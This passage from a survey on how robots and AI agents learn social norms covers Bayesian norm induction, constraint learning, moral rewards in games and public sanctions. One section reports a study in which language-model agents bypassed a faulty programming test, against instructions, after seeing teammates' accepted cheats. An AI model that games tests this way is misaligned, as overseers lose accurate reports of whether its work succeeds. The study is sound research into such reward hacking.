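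Scheutz and Little's algorithm is also very sensitive to exceptions. In the earlier example of the ten medication deliveries, the one silent entry would be enough for it to classify both ways of entering as permitted, and the robot would then choose whichever was faster.

### Weighing candidate norms by Bayes' rule

A robot that reasons in probabilities can still infer a norm when the people it observes occasionally break it. It starts with a list of candidate norms, gives each one a prior probability and uses Bayes' rule to update that probability after every observation. The more probable an observation is if the norm exists, compared with if it doesn't, the more it raises the norm's probability.

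Suppose the robot wonders whether hospital staff are forbidden to cut through the families' waiting room. It gives this prohibition a prior of 0.1. If there were no such norm, each person would take the shortcut half the time. The robot then watches ten people, and all ten walk around. If the norm exists and everyone obeys it, the probability of this is 1. If it doesn't exist, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The new probability of the norm is

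0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99

If people instead break norms 5% of the time, the robot's belief in the norm is still about 0.99 after ten detours. If nine people walk around and one cuts through, it drops only to 0.78.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that infer explicit norms from observed behaviour. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests but share one set of norms. When several of them pass up something they would have wanted, a shared prohibition is a good explanation. To work out how probable an action is under a candidate norm, the agent plans what someone following that norm would do, then applies the exponential choice model used in inverse reinforcement learning.

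The agents lived in a simulated world where they ate apples for reward. Apples grew back more slowly as a nearby river became polluted, and each agent had its own territory. A newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. One norm was not to take apples from another agent's territory, and another required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. The newcomer considered 68 possible norms, gave each a prior probability of 0.05, and adopted those whose probability reached 0.95.

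Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer agent learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn norms by trial and error had needed millions. But the newcomer had a large head start, because it began with a list of all 68 candidate norms, which the researchers had written out, and an accurate model of how its world worked.

It also learned many norms that didn't exist. After 300 steps it had adopted 83% of the five real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, this figure fell to 6%. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found two main causes:

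- *Accidental compliance.* The newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The river never got that dirty, because the cleaner kept cleaning it.
- *Overlapping rules.* A river that is more than 40% dirty is also more than 30% dirty. The newcomer judged each candidate separately to save computation, so the same behaviour counted in favour of several versions of one rule.

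The newcomer missed one real norm for a different reason. An agent in the role of farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples, but it had to chase the cleaner to deliver them and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's belief in this obligation averaged only 0.4, because it often mistook a duty that was hard to fulfil for no duty. Kasenberg and Scheutz had a similar problem with the agent that tried constantly and succeeded 1% of the time.

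In another experiment, experienced agents died and newcomers with no knowledge of the norms replaced them. A prohibition on overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations died out, and even lifespans of 600 steps didn't reliably prevent this. Each obligation applied to a single role, so a newcomer had at most one or two agents to learn it from. Every ten steps, agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, and they often abandoned an obligation halfway through.

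Norms even emerged among three agents that started with none. Each agent followed norms it thought might exist, the others took its behaviour as evidence for those norms, and the group came to agree without any punishment. Many of the resulting norms benefited nobody, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think the agents' built-in motive to comply with whatever they believed to be a norm helped to stabilise such rules.

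### Mistaking the best action for a duty

Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the actions their robot calls obligatory may simply be the best ones available. This is almost certainly true of most of the 278 obligations in the basket task. They prescribe a direction to walk from a given square of the floor, which shoppers don't demand of one another. The mislabelling may be harmless if the rules only keep the robot out of trouble, but it matters if the robot also corrects people who walk a different way.

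Kasenberg and colleagues showed how easily norm inference finds norms that aren't there. They placed an agent on a grid of sixteen squares with random rewards, which it tried only to collect. Their method still inferred norms from its behaviour, and an apprentice that followed these norms often earned nearly as much reward as the agent itself. They count this as a strength because the method can reproduce useful behaviour even when the demonstrator has no norms, but it is a weakness for a robot that needs to know what a community demands.

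Bayesian induction is somewhat protected against mistaking shared preferences for norms, because it infers norms from behaviour that self-interest doesn't explain. This protection depends on how accurately the robot models what people want. If the model includes their wish for coffee but not their taste for milk, the robot will see nearly everyone spending time and effort on milk for no apparent benefit, which a norm requiring milk would explain very well.

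### Prohibitions that nobody breaks

The ten people who avoided the waiting room were informative because half of them would otherwise have gone through it. Most prohibitions concern things that people seldom want to do. Suppose that, without a prohibition, staff would lie down on an empty patient bed 2% of the times they pass one. If the robot watches ten people walk past and none of them lies down, its belief in a prohibition rises only from 0.1 to 0.12, because the probability of this happening without a prohibition is 0.82. It would need to watch about 340 people walk past without lying down to become as confident as it was about the waiting room.

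Alcaraz lists how to detect prohibitions without enforcement as a separate research question. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes one answer, inverse constraint learning. The robot already knows what the expert was trying to achieve, and it infers a prohibition wherever the expert passed up behaviour that would have earned a high reward. For example, Pac-Man leaving the edible ghosts alone is evidence of a rule against eating them.

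Even then, several sets of prohibitions may fit the same demonstrations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) explains that the usual solution is to find the smallest set that accounts for what the expert did. Scheutz and Little's default does the opposite and forbids everything the robot hasn't seen. A robot with too many prohibitions will be clumsy and may get stuck, while one with too few will sooner or later break a norm that never came up in the demonstrations. The cautious default seems the better starting point for a robot among patients, provided people can add permissions later.

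The inferred prohibition may also have the wrong boundaries. If an expert driver avoids a tree, the learner may infer a rule against hitting the tree and against entering any state from which the driver could no longer avoid it. The size of this zone depends on how well the expert's vehicle steers and brakes. A robot with worse brakes that copied the zone would have too little room to avoid the tree.

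### When common practice is bad practice

All these methods assume that people mostly do what they should. On the ward where half the visitors take phone calls at the bedside even though everyone disapproves, Scheutz and Little's robot would classify the calls as permitted, and a Bayesian robot would find little evidence of a rule against them.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a comparable problem in language-model agents. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed agents not to bypass the tests or write code to fit them, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submitted code. Vaid used released models and did no training, so any influence came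 from examples and messages that the agents read while working.

In teams of 4 and 16, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat later cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also tested the effect directly by planting cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in one model and from 17% to 58% in another. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions were unlabelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

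Vaid compares this to research on descriptive norms, which are people's impressions of what others in their group do. People become less inclined to follow a rule when they see others break it with approval. The agents had an explicit demand in their instructions and evidence of a contrary practice in the record, and most followed the practice.

There is a less social explanation, which Vaid also considers. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and the record showed agents some code that passed. They may have copied a method without taking it for a norm. Several results bear on this:

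- A working cheat with no author attached raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing it to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. This favours the idea that agents copied a method.
- After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents who saw one still cheated. This also suggests that approval isn't necessary.
- A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code stayed the same. This favours the idea that acceptance works as permission.
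- Of the lone agents who read only a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, with no example to copy. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record did so.

Both explanations are probably partly true. Not every model behaved this way, however. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so a model can see a bad practice without adopting it, at least in this task. It is unclear from the experiments why this model behaved differently.

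The agents weren't running a norm-learning algorithm. The results don't show what one would have done, but this is easy to work out for Scheutz and Little's. If one teammate had cheated and another had stopped and explained, it would have classified both actions as permitted. If every teammate had cheated, it would have classified cheating as obligatory. The algorithm lets explicit instructions override what the robot infers from silence, but it has no step for discounting demonstrators who break a stated rule.

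Evidence that a rule is enforced can raise compliance. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models on buying office supplies under an environmental regulation that made the lawful choice nearly twice as expensive. Compliance rose sharply in several models, in one case from 8% to 92%, when they were told that a peer company had been fined. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two. The increase doesn't prove that the models saw the fine as a sign of what the community demands, because a fine also makes a violation look more expensive.

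Two recent projects on newcomers to a community distinguish more directly between what people do and what they demand of others. In *NormGym* (2026), a newcomer has to infer an unfamiliar norm from others' behaviour and from public sanctions. Compliant behaviour only narrows down the possible norms, whereas a sanction is direct evidence that the community rejects a particular act. In *Reading the Room* (2026), the newcomers are language models that estimate what each of the other agents believes the norm to be and, separately, how strongly that agent enforces it. A robot that kept these two judgements apart could see half the visitors take phone calls and still learn the norm against doing so from the few times a nurse asks someone to hang up.

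## Learning by trial and error

A robot that only watches people learns nothing about actions that nobody takes. Suppose the hospital robot could announce itself with a soft chime instead of speaking. Nurses don't chime, so the robot can't learn about the chime by watching them. By trying it, the robot could learn whether patients hear it and look up, and how people respond, such as whether a patient smiles or a nurse tells it to stop.

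Responses to the robot's own actions matter because people may demand different things of a robot than of each other. Patients who don't mind a nurse looking in on them at night might object to a robot doing so, and the robot couldn't learn this by watching nurses.

### Asking as a way of exploring

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) treats asking a question as another exploratory action. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden. The agent assigns probabilities to what the hidden part might be and updates them after each observation. The paper includes the correct moral standard in the hidden part, as a fact about the world that the agent can learn about but can't change.

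Their first example is "Cake or Death", a deliberately absurd problem from Armstrong. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and it gives each option a 0.5 probability of being the ethical one. It can ask a companion, who always answers correctly, or it can end the problem by baking a cake for one person or killing three people.

| Plan | Payoff if baking is ethical | Payoff if killing is ethical | Expected payoff at even odds |
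|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking earns no reward, so its value comes only from the better decision that follows. Asking delays that decision by one step, which reduces its value to 2γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, asking is worth 1.8 and is still the best plan. If γ is below 0.75, the agent does better by killing at once.

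This happens partly because the payoffs include no penalty for the wrong action. An agent that kills three people when it should have baked a cake gets 0, the same as for asking a question. If that mistake cost 30, killing at once would be worth −13.5, and even a very impatient agent would bake a cake instead. The starting probabilities matter too. An agent that was 95% sure that killing is ethical would expect 2.85 from killing at once. With γ at 0.9, it would expect only 2.61 from asking first, so it would kill without checking. (Knoks and Slavkovik object to the example itself, because it makes killing morally right in one of its states.)

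Treating the moral standard as a hidden fact solves a problem with an earlier design. *Cake, or death!* presents a formula in which an agent scores each action by averaging its value under the possible standards, weighted by how likely each standard is to be correct. Abel and colleagues explain that such an agent may have a reason to avoid learning. Suppose it can predict that its companion will answer "cake", but keeps its beliefs at even odds until it hears the answer. Killing now is worth 1.5, whereas asking leads to a cake worth 1, so the agent doesn't ask. If the standard is a hidden fact, the agent updates its beliefs as soon as it can predict the answer, because the prediction is evidence about the standard, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

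In their second example, "Burning Room", asking has a cost of 0.5. Someone sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether this person cares more about the object or about the robot. If there is a fire, the short route destroys the robot with a probability of 0.7. The long route is safe for the robot, but the object burns with a probability of 0.05 before the robot gets there. With a fire and no discounting, Abel and colleagues' figures give these values:

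| Plan | Person values the object more | Person values the robot more | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6.5 | −11 | −2.25 |
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Ask, then choose | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

They conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire. At even odds, though, their own numbers slightly favour taking the long route without asking. The answer can improve the outcome by only 0.8, and only if the person values the object more. Asking is the best plan when the robot is between about 63% and 97% sure that the object matters more. (The table also contains an inconsistency. The 6.5 assumes that a robot destroyed in the fire still delivers the object, and the −11 assumes that it doesn't. If it never does, the short route is worse than the long one in both cases and the robot has no reason to ask.)

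An agent of this kind weighs what it might learn against the downside of finding out. Abel and colleagues think this is particularly important in ethics, because the agent wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong. This holds only if the agent already thinks the experiments might be very bad. In "Cake or Death" as written, a wrongful killing carries no penalty, so the agent would lack this safeguard.

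The approach also requires someone to list the possible moral standards in advance. The agent learns which one is correct, but it can't discover one that isn't on the list. Finding the best plan is computationally intractable even when the number of steps is fixed, so larger problems would need approximations.

### Learning what people will accept

A robot can also learn from the way people react to its offers. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, the philosopher Julia Haas proposes a gridworld in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. The gridworld is based on the Ultimatum Game, which economists use to study fairness. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often turn down offers they consider unfair, even though accepting would leave them with more money.

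An agent rewarded only with money could learn to make fair offers by having unfair ones rejected. Suppose it has 10 coins to divide and can offer another person 2 or 5, and that people accept 2 only 30% of the time but always accept 5. The agent earns nothing when an offer is rejected, so offering 2 earns it 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 coins on average, while offering 5 earns it 5. After enough rejections, the agent will settle on the equal split.

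This agent has learned how much unfairness people will tolerate. In a variant called the impunity game, the proposer keeps their share even if the other player refuses the offer. The agent would go back to offering 2, because it now keeps 8 coins whatever happens. If it also received a bonus of 4 for an equal split, it would go on offering 5, since 5 + 4 is more than 8. An agent needs a second reward of this kind to make a real trade-off between profit and fairness.

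In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, which Haas co-wrote, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) propose a related test. They argue that morally motivated behaviour should persist even as an agent has to give up more for it, so researchers can learn something about an agent's motives by increasing what it has to give up. Suppose the agent has 100 coins to divide in the impunity game and considers offering 20 or 50. Offering 50 now costs it 30 coins more than offering 20, and a bonus of 4 is no longer enough to make it choose the equal split. The test would be useful for any agent that behaved well when it had to give up little to do so.

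### Moral rewards in social dilemmas

Haas's gridworld is a theoretical proposal, but Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) trained agents with moral rewards and observed how they treated each other in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used three games in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

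The agents used Q-learning and based each choice on both players' previous moves. The selfish agent learned from its own payoff. The other types learned from an intrinsic reward, which the program calculated from the moves and payoffs according to a simplified moral theory. In the table, m is the agent's payoff and o is the opponent's. The last three columns show the reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the opponent also cooperated in the previous round.

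| Agent | Reward | Both cooperate | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | m | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | m + o | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Equality | 1 − abs(m − o) / (m + o) | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | Half the equality reward plus half the kindness reward (scaled to a maximum of 1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

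Tennant and colleagues paired every type of agent with every other for 10,000 rounds and repeated each pairing 100 times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. By the end of every run, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents cooperated with everyone, including the selfish agent, which exploited them.

The utilitarian agent's reward explains why it kept cooperating with a defector. The two players' payoffs add up to 5 if it cooperates and 4 if it defects, so it gets a higher reward by letting itself be exploited. The deontological agent also kept cooperating, but its reward doesn't explain why, because it is 0 for either response to a defector. With estimates that start at 0, the Q-values of the two actions stay tied, and the program may have picked cooperation whenever there was a tie.

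The equality agent gets the same reward for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation. It defended itself against the selfish agent by defecting, but it ended up in mutual defection with other equality agents in half the runs. It exploited the more cooperative types in 15–20% of runs. When Tennant and colleagues trained it for longer, it slowly learned to cooperate, so these figures partly reflect unfinished learning. Mixing equality with kindness protected against exploitation only when equality had a very high weight.

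The other two games give players less reason to defect. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and in the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is the best. The selfish agent never reached mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the four cooperative types, it reached mutual cooperation in more than 40% of runs in the Volunteer's Dilemma and more than 55% in the Stag Hunt. An agent may therefore look cooperative in one game because of the payoffs and defect when they change.

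The designers wrote each norm into the reward, and the agents learned by trial and error how to satisfy it. The experiments are therefore more useful for finding out what a norm leads to when others don't share it than for studying how agents might discover norms. For example, a simulation can reveal that rewarding an agent for maximising the total payoff makes it easy to exploit, which its designer might not have expected. Norms that call for retaliation, such as defecting against defectors, might have fared better, but Tennant and colleagues did not test them.

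### Moral rewards for language models

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used the same kind of reward to train Gemma 2, a small open language model with about 2 billion parameters. The model played a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Its prompt contained a payoff table, the previous moves and a question about which move, labelled "action1" or "action2", would achieve the highest possible score. The prompt didn't mention the game's name, cooperation or morality. The deontological version of the reward subtracted 3 whenever the model defected against an opponent who had just cooperated.

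In the main experiments, the opponent was a program that played tit for tat, copying the model's previous move. Over 1,000 training episodes, the results depended on the reward:

- With the game's own payoffs, the model learned to defect.
- With the deontological reward, it stopped defecting against cooperators almost entirely. It also came to prefer cooperation generally, which the reward didn't require.
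- With the utilitarian reward, it learned mutual cooperation.
- With the game's payoffs plus the deontological penalty, it cooperated and defected about equally often overall, but avoided defecting against a cooperator.

The last result suggests that an agent can pursue its own gain and still follow a norm. Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the game's payoffs for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. The models partly unlearned their selfish strategy during the second phase. In later tests, they played much like models trained only on moral rewards.

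To see whether the training carried over, Tennant and colleagues tested the models on four other games with new action names and an opponent that moved at random. The deontological model hardly ever defected against a cooperator in any of them, and it mostly defected against defectors. The utilitarian model did less well by its own standard, total payoff, because it cooperated nearly all the time, and in one of the games the total is highest when both players defect. It had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total, since both called for the same action in the Prisoner's Dilemma it was trained on.

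The model may have learned an even simpler rule of choosing the lower-numbered action. Cooperation was "action1" in training and "action3" in the new games, where defection was "action4", so this rule would have led it to cooperate in every game. The rule can't explain the behaviour of the deontological model, whose choices depended on the opponent's last move. But when Tennant and colleagues reused the training names with their meanings swapped, the models' behaviour changed, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models had attached fixed meanings to those names. The trained models also chose between the names in a similar pattern when given unrelated prompts with no payoffs, especially if the prompt mentioned a game or another player's action.

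*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the games used for training and testing were too similar to prove that the moral strategy generalises. *Pedagogical Games* describes a more demanding test, in which a language model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the model trained on repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot, and when the difficulty of the game suited its abilities. Two-player reciprocity games, like those of Tennant and colleagues, did not have this effect. The result makes it more plausible that models can learn something general from moral rewards, though the choice of game matters a good deal.

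Fixed moral rewards have other limits. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that ethical constraints can make language models more cooperative but also easier for self-interested agents to exploit. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* says predefined rewards are transparent and require few resources, but criticises them as simple and inflexible. An agent can get better at earning such a reward without detecting that its community's moral views have changed. To detect this, it would have to learn from how others react.

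### Learning from public sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn by trial and error in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. The agents live in a simulated world and can punish each other by firing a beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval. Every agent in the group then receives a record of who could have punished whom, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it fired. Agents change colour according to what they have recently done, so the potential punisher's view contains evidence of the other agent's behaviour.

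Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. The agent has a built-in motivation to punish whatever its classifier predicts the group will disapprove of. Being hit as punishment lowers an agent's reward, so it learns through ordinary reinforcement learning to avoid behaviour that gets it punished.

Public sanctions let agents learn from each other's mistakes, so each agent has to explore less on its own. If a doctor scolds one robot for vacuuming during a ward round, every robot with access to the record can learn not to do it. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine human drivers and self-driving cars honking at each other, with the self-driving cars using a shared database to adapt to local customs in different cities.

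In two simulated problems where agents could benefit from others' efforts without contributing, groups with these classifiers developed norms that reduced free-riding. The agents also coordinated on the same way of cooperating, and each earned more. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute this to a bandwagon effect. Early in training, agents explore, and may by chance punish one action slightly more often than another. The classifiers learn this difference. The agents then punish that action more, which gives the classifiers more evidence that the group disapproves of it.

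The bandwagon effect can establish a poor norm as easily as a good one. The norms that Vinitsky and colleagues' agents settled on were not always better than the alternatives, which the researchers regard as realistic. Human norms can preserve inefficient practices or discriminate against people. Others are "silly rules", which neither help nor harm anyone directly. Vinitsky and colleagues cite research on such rules by Köster and others (2022), who also showed that a shared, hand-written classifier can help agents learn to enforce and follow norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents produced similarly pointless rules without any punishment. Tennant and colleagues' review of hybrid methods lists the risk of learning inefficient norms in social dilemmas as a drawback of bottom-up learning.

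But learning an arbitrary rule isn't necessarily a mistake for a robot joining an existing community. If hospital staff demand that nobody sit in a certain chair, and people comply, that is a norm even if it serves no purpose. A robot that looked only for harmful results would never discover it, because the only bad result of sitting there is that someone objects. People's reactions are therefore especially useful evidence of arbitrary norms. Vinitsky and colleagues mostly show how groups of their agents create norms, which is a different task from learning a community's existing norms.

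Treating silence as approval would produce misleading data on the ward where half the visitors take phone calls. Suppose nurses object to only one call in ten because they are busy or want to avoid an argument. The record would contain nine approvals for every disapproval, and a classifier that gave only yes-or-no answers would label phone calls acceptable. A classifier that gave probabilities would do better. If nurses object to 10% of phone calls and never object to visitors reading magazines, the difference is good evidence of a norm.

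The robot would also have to recognise sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues assume that all agents know which acts are sanctions. This is a strong assumption even in their own example of honking, because drivers honk to warn each other as well as to complain. People can usually tell the difference from context, but a robot that couldn't would treat warnings as sanctions and learn norms from them.

### The cost of exploring

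An agent can learn from people's reactions that they don't want an action only after someone has taken it. In the social dilemmas that Tennant and colleagues studied, agents chose every move at random at first, and the share of random moves fell steadily to zero over 10,000 rounds. This comes to about 5,000 random moves, half of them defections. Even the deontological agent, which ended up never defecting, would have broken its norm about 2,500 times while learning to play against a constant cooperator.

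An agent can make many more mistakes while learning when norms depend on the situation. In the earlier example, the hospital robot walked in on about 57 patients before it learned to announce itself. An agent that stores its Q-values in a table learns each state separately. If five yes-or-no features divide the patient's room into 32 variants, and the robot starts with the same wrong estimates in each, it will walk in on about 1,800 patients before it learns to announce itself in all of them. A neural network could apply some of what it learned in one variant to others. Tennant and colleagues suggest that language models may also need less exploration because they start with some knowledge of the world.

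Some norms are unsuitable for learning by trial and error, however quickly an agent learns. A robot shouldn't have to give one patient another's medication to learn that this is forbidden.

Designers can avoid some of these violations by letting agents explore in simulation. All the training experiments in this section took place in simulated worlds or games, where defection hurts nobody. Simulation works well for questions such as whether the robot can get a trolley around a corner without hitting a bed. It is much less reliable for predicting how people will respond, because the designers have to program the simulated patients' reactions. If they assume that patients like the chime, the robot will learn this even if real patients don't. Tennant and colleagues also list badly specified simulations among the weaknesses of bottom-up learning.

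Asking is often better than experimenting when people already know the answer. Suppose a chime that patients accept would give the robot 0.1 more reward per visit than speaking, or 100 more over an expected 1,000 visits. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that patients will accept it, so finding out has an expected benefit of 50. If annoying one patient carries a penalty of 5, a single trial has an expected penalty of 2.5 and is well worth it. If the chime might instead startle a heart patient, with a penalty of 300, the expected penalty is 150 and the robot shouldn't try it. Asking a nurse, with a penalty of 0.5, is better than experimenting in both cases.

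This assumes that the nurse knows how patients will react, which may not be true for something as unfamiliar as a chiming robot. The robot also has to know that there is something to ask about. The agent in "Cake or Death" starts with the right question, but a robot that has never considered whether people mind being watched while they sleep won't ask about it.

The third option is to restrict what the robot may try. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein propose systems that optimise a task while following an ethical framework. Applied to exploration, this would let the hospital robot experiment with different delivery routes but never with different medication. A robot that reliably obeys a correct restriction commits no violations of that kind, even on its first day. But someone has to supply the restriction, so the robot doesn't learn that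 norm by exploring. Scheutz and Little's robot takes its restrictions from demonstrations, which saves the designers work but rules out the chime.

Restrictions can also hide problems from designers. Tennant and colleagues could have forced their language model to output only the two permitted actions, but they thought training the model this way might hide undesirable behaviour. Instead, they gave it a penalty of 6 for any other output. The penalty lets designers see what the model would do if nothing stopped it. This is useful in a game, but it doesn't justify letting a robot make mistakes with real patients.

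A hospital would probably need all three. It could forbid the robot to experiment with anything that might seriously hurt someone, have it practise physical skills in simulation, and let it ask staff about norms they can explain. The robot would then run real experiments only on things like the chime, where a mistake does little harm and nobody yet knows how people will respond. Trial and error would play a much smaller role than it does in the simulations, but it would teach the robot some norms that it couldn't learn from a rule book or a demonstration.

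## Activating norms by situation

A hospital robot that has learned a hundred norms must still work out which ones apply when it enters a room. People seem to do this quickly, and often without trying. In well-known research, the sight of a library was enough to bring to mind the norm of being quiet. Malle and colleagues ran two experiments to measure how closely people tie norms to particular situations.

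### Norms that pictures bring to mind

In the norm-generation study, 80 people recruited online each looked at four of eight pictured scenes, including a library, a beach, a boardroom and a cave. They had a minute per picture to type either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here". They produced an average of 3.7 to 7.4 norms per scene, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions.

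Malle and colleagues then took the ten most frequently mentioned norms of each type for each scene, for a total of 80 prescriptions and 80 prohibitions. Seventy of the prescriptions appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the prohibitions. On average, a prohibition appeared in about one other scene, and a prescription in 0.125 other scenes.

The norm-detection study asked 100 people to judge norms instead of thinking them up. They saw four scenes with 14 actions each. Some participants pressed a key to say whether each action was prescribed in the scene, and others whether it was prohibited. Half of the actions came from the scene's own list and half from the lists for other scenes. People accepted 92–93% of a scene's own prescriptions and about half of those from other scenes. The source made much less difference for prohibitions, where acceptance rates were all between 70% and 82%.

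Reaction times followed the same pattern. People took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to recognise a scene's own prescriptions and about 1.3 to 1.5 seconds for everything else. They were no faster at recognising a scene's own prohibitions than those from other scenes. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) used the same two tasks in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* and also found that prescriptions are more specific to a context than prohibitions and come to mind faster.

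The generation study probably overstates how specific prescriptions are to each scene. It measures what occurs to people within a minute, and when Malle and colleagues asked directly, people accepted about half of the prescriptions from other scenes. The scenes were also very different, so prescriptions such as putting on sunscreen naturally came up for only some of them. A hospital robot has to distinguish situations that look almost the same, such as a patient's room with and without a visitor, and neither study tested this. Both studies also recorded what people say about norms, which may differ from what they would demand of someone in front of them.

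Still, the difference between the two types of norm is large, which suggests giving the robot a short list of prescriptions for each context and a list of prohibitions that hold in many places. Malle and colleagues put most weight on the prescriptions, because people would think of them at once on entering a room and expect the robot to follow them.

### Planning with only the norms in force

The most direct way to make a robot's plans depend on norms is to add the norms to the state, but each norm added doubles the number of states. If the robot can be in 100 positions, and each of ten norms can be active or inactive, it must plan for 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 states.

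Krishnamoorthy (2019), in *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems*, describes a cheaper alternative, the modular normative decision process. It works in three steps:

1. The designer sets up an ordinary decision process for the task alone, with no norms in it.
2. For every combination of norms that can be active together, the program copies this process, adds the penalties for breaking those norms, and works out the best policy in advance.
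3. While the robot is working, it checks at every step which norms are active, looks up the matching policy and takes one action from it.

If no more than two of the ten norms can be active at once, there are 56 combinations (including the one with no active norms), so the program solves 56 problems with 100 states each. When someone changes a norm, only the combinations that include it need new policies. But if all ten norms can overlap, there are 1,024 combinations and the program saves no work. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that in the worst case the modular process turns back into the full one.

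Switching between policies can also trap the robot in a loop. Suppose the shortest way to the pharmacy leads through the families' waiting room, and the norm against cutting through becomes active at the door. At the door, the robot follows the policy that includes this norm and heads towards the long corridor. One step later the norm is inactive, so the robot follows the policy without norms and returns to the door. It could repeat these steps indefinitely.

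In Krishnamoorthy's solution, the robot checks whether it is repeating the same action in the same state. If so, it switches to a policy that accounts for every norm involved in the loop, wherever the robot is. The robot would then take the long corridor all the way.

In tests on randomly generated problems, planning with all norms at once took exponentially longer as the number of norms grew. The modular version was orders of magnitude faster and earned only slightly less reward. In a traffic simulation, an agent using the modular version obeyed lane directions, speed limits and stop signs, but ignored them all during a hospital emergency, which took priority over them.

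All this assumes that the active norms have been identified. Krishnamoorthy identifies them with a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the situation. A program built the tree from a survey in which people rated the priority of various norms in household scenes, each described by 11 features. Danger was the feature that best separated the scenes, so the first question is whether there is danger. If there is, the next question is where, and if the place is private, such as a bedroom, the one after that is whether there is an emergency. The sequence of questions and answers also explains why the robot treated a norm as active.

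### Learning when each norm applies

In Krishnamoorthy's system, people supply the penalties for breaking norms. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes learning both the rewards and the conditions from demonstrations. The method, CNIRL, extends the inverse reinforcement learning described earlier, which infers a single reward function.

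CNIRL keeps the state and the context apart. The state is whatever matters for the task, such as the robot's position. The context is whatever affects which norms apply, such as whether a patient has asked a question. Each norm k has its own reward function R_k, and the task has another, R₀. A neural network looks at the state s and the context c and gives the task and every norm an activation score g_k. The scores are never negative and always add up to 1. The agent then either follows the highest-scoring reward function alone or combines them all:

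R(s, c) = g₀(s, c)R₀(s) + g₁(s, c)R₁(s) + g₂(s, c)R₂(s) + …

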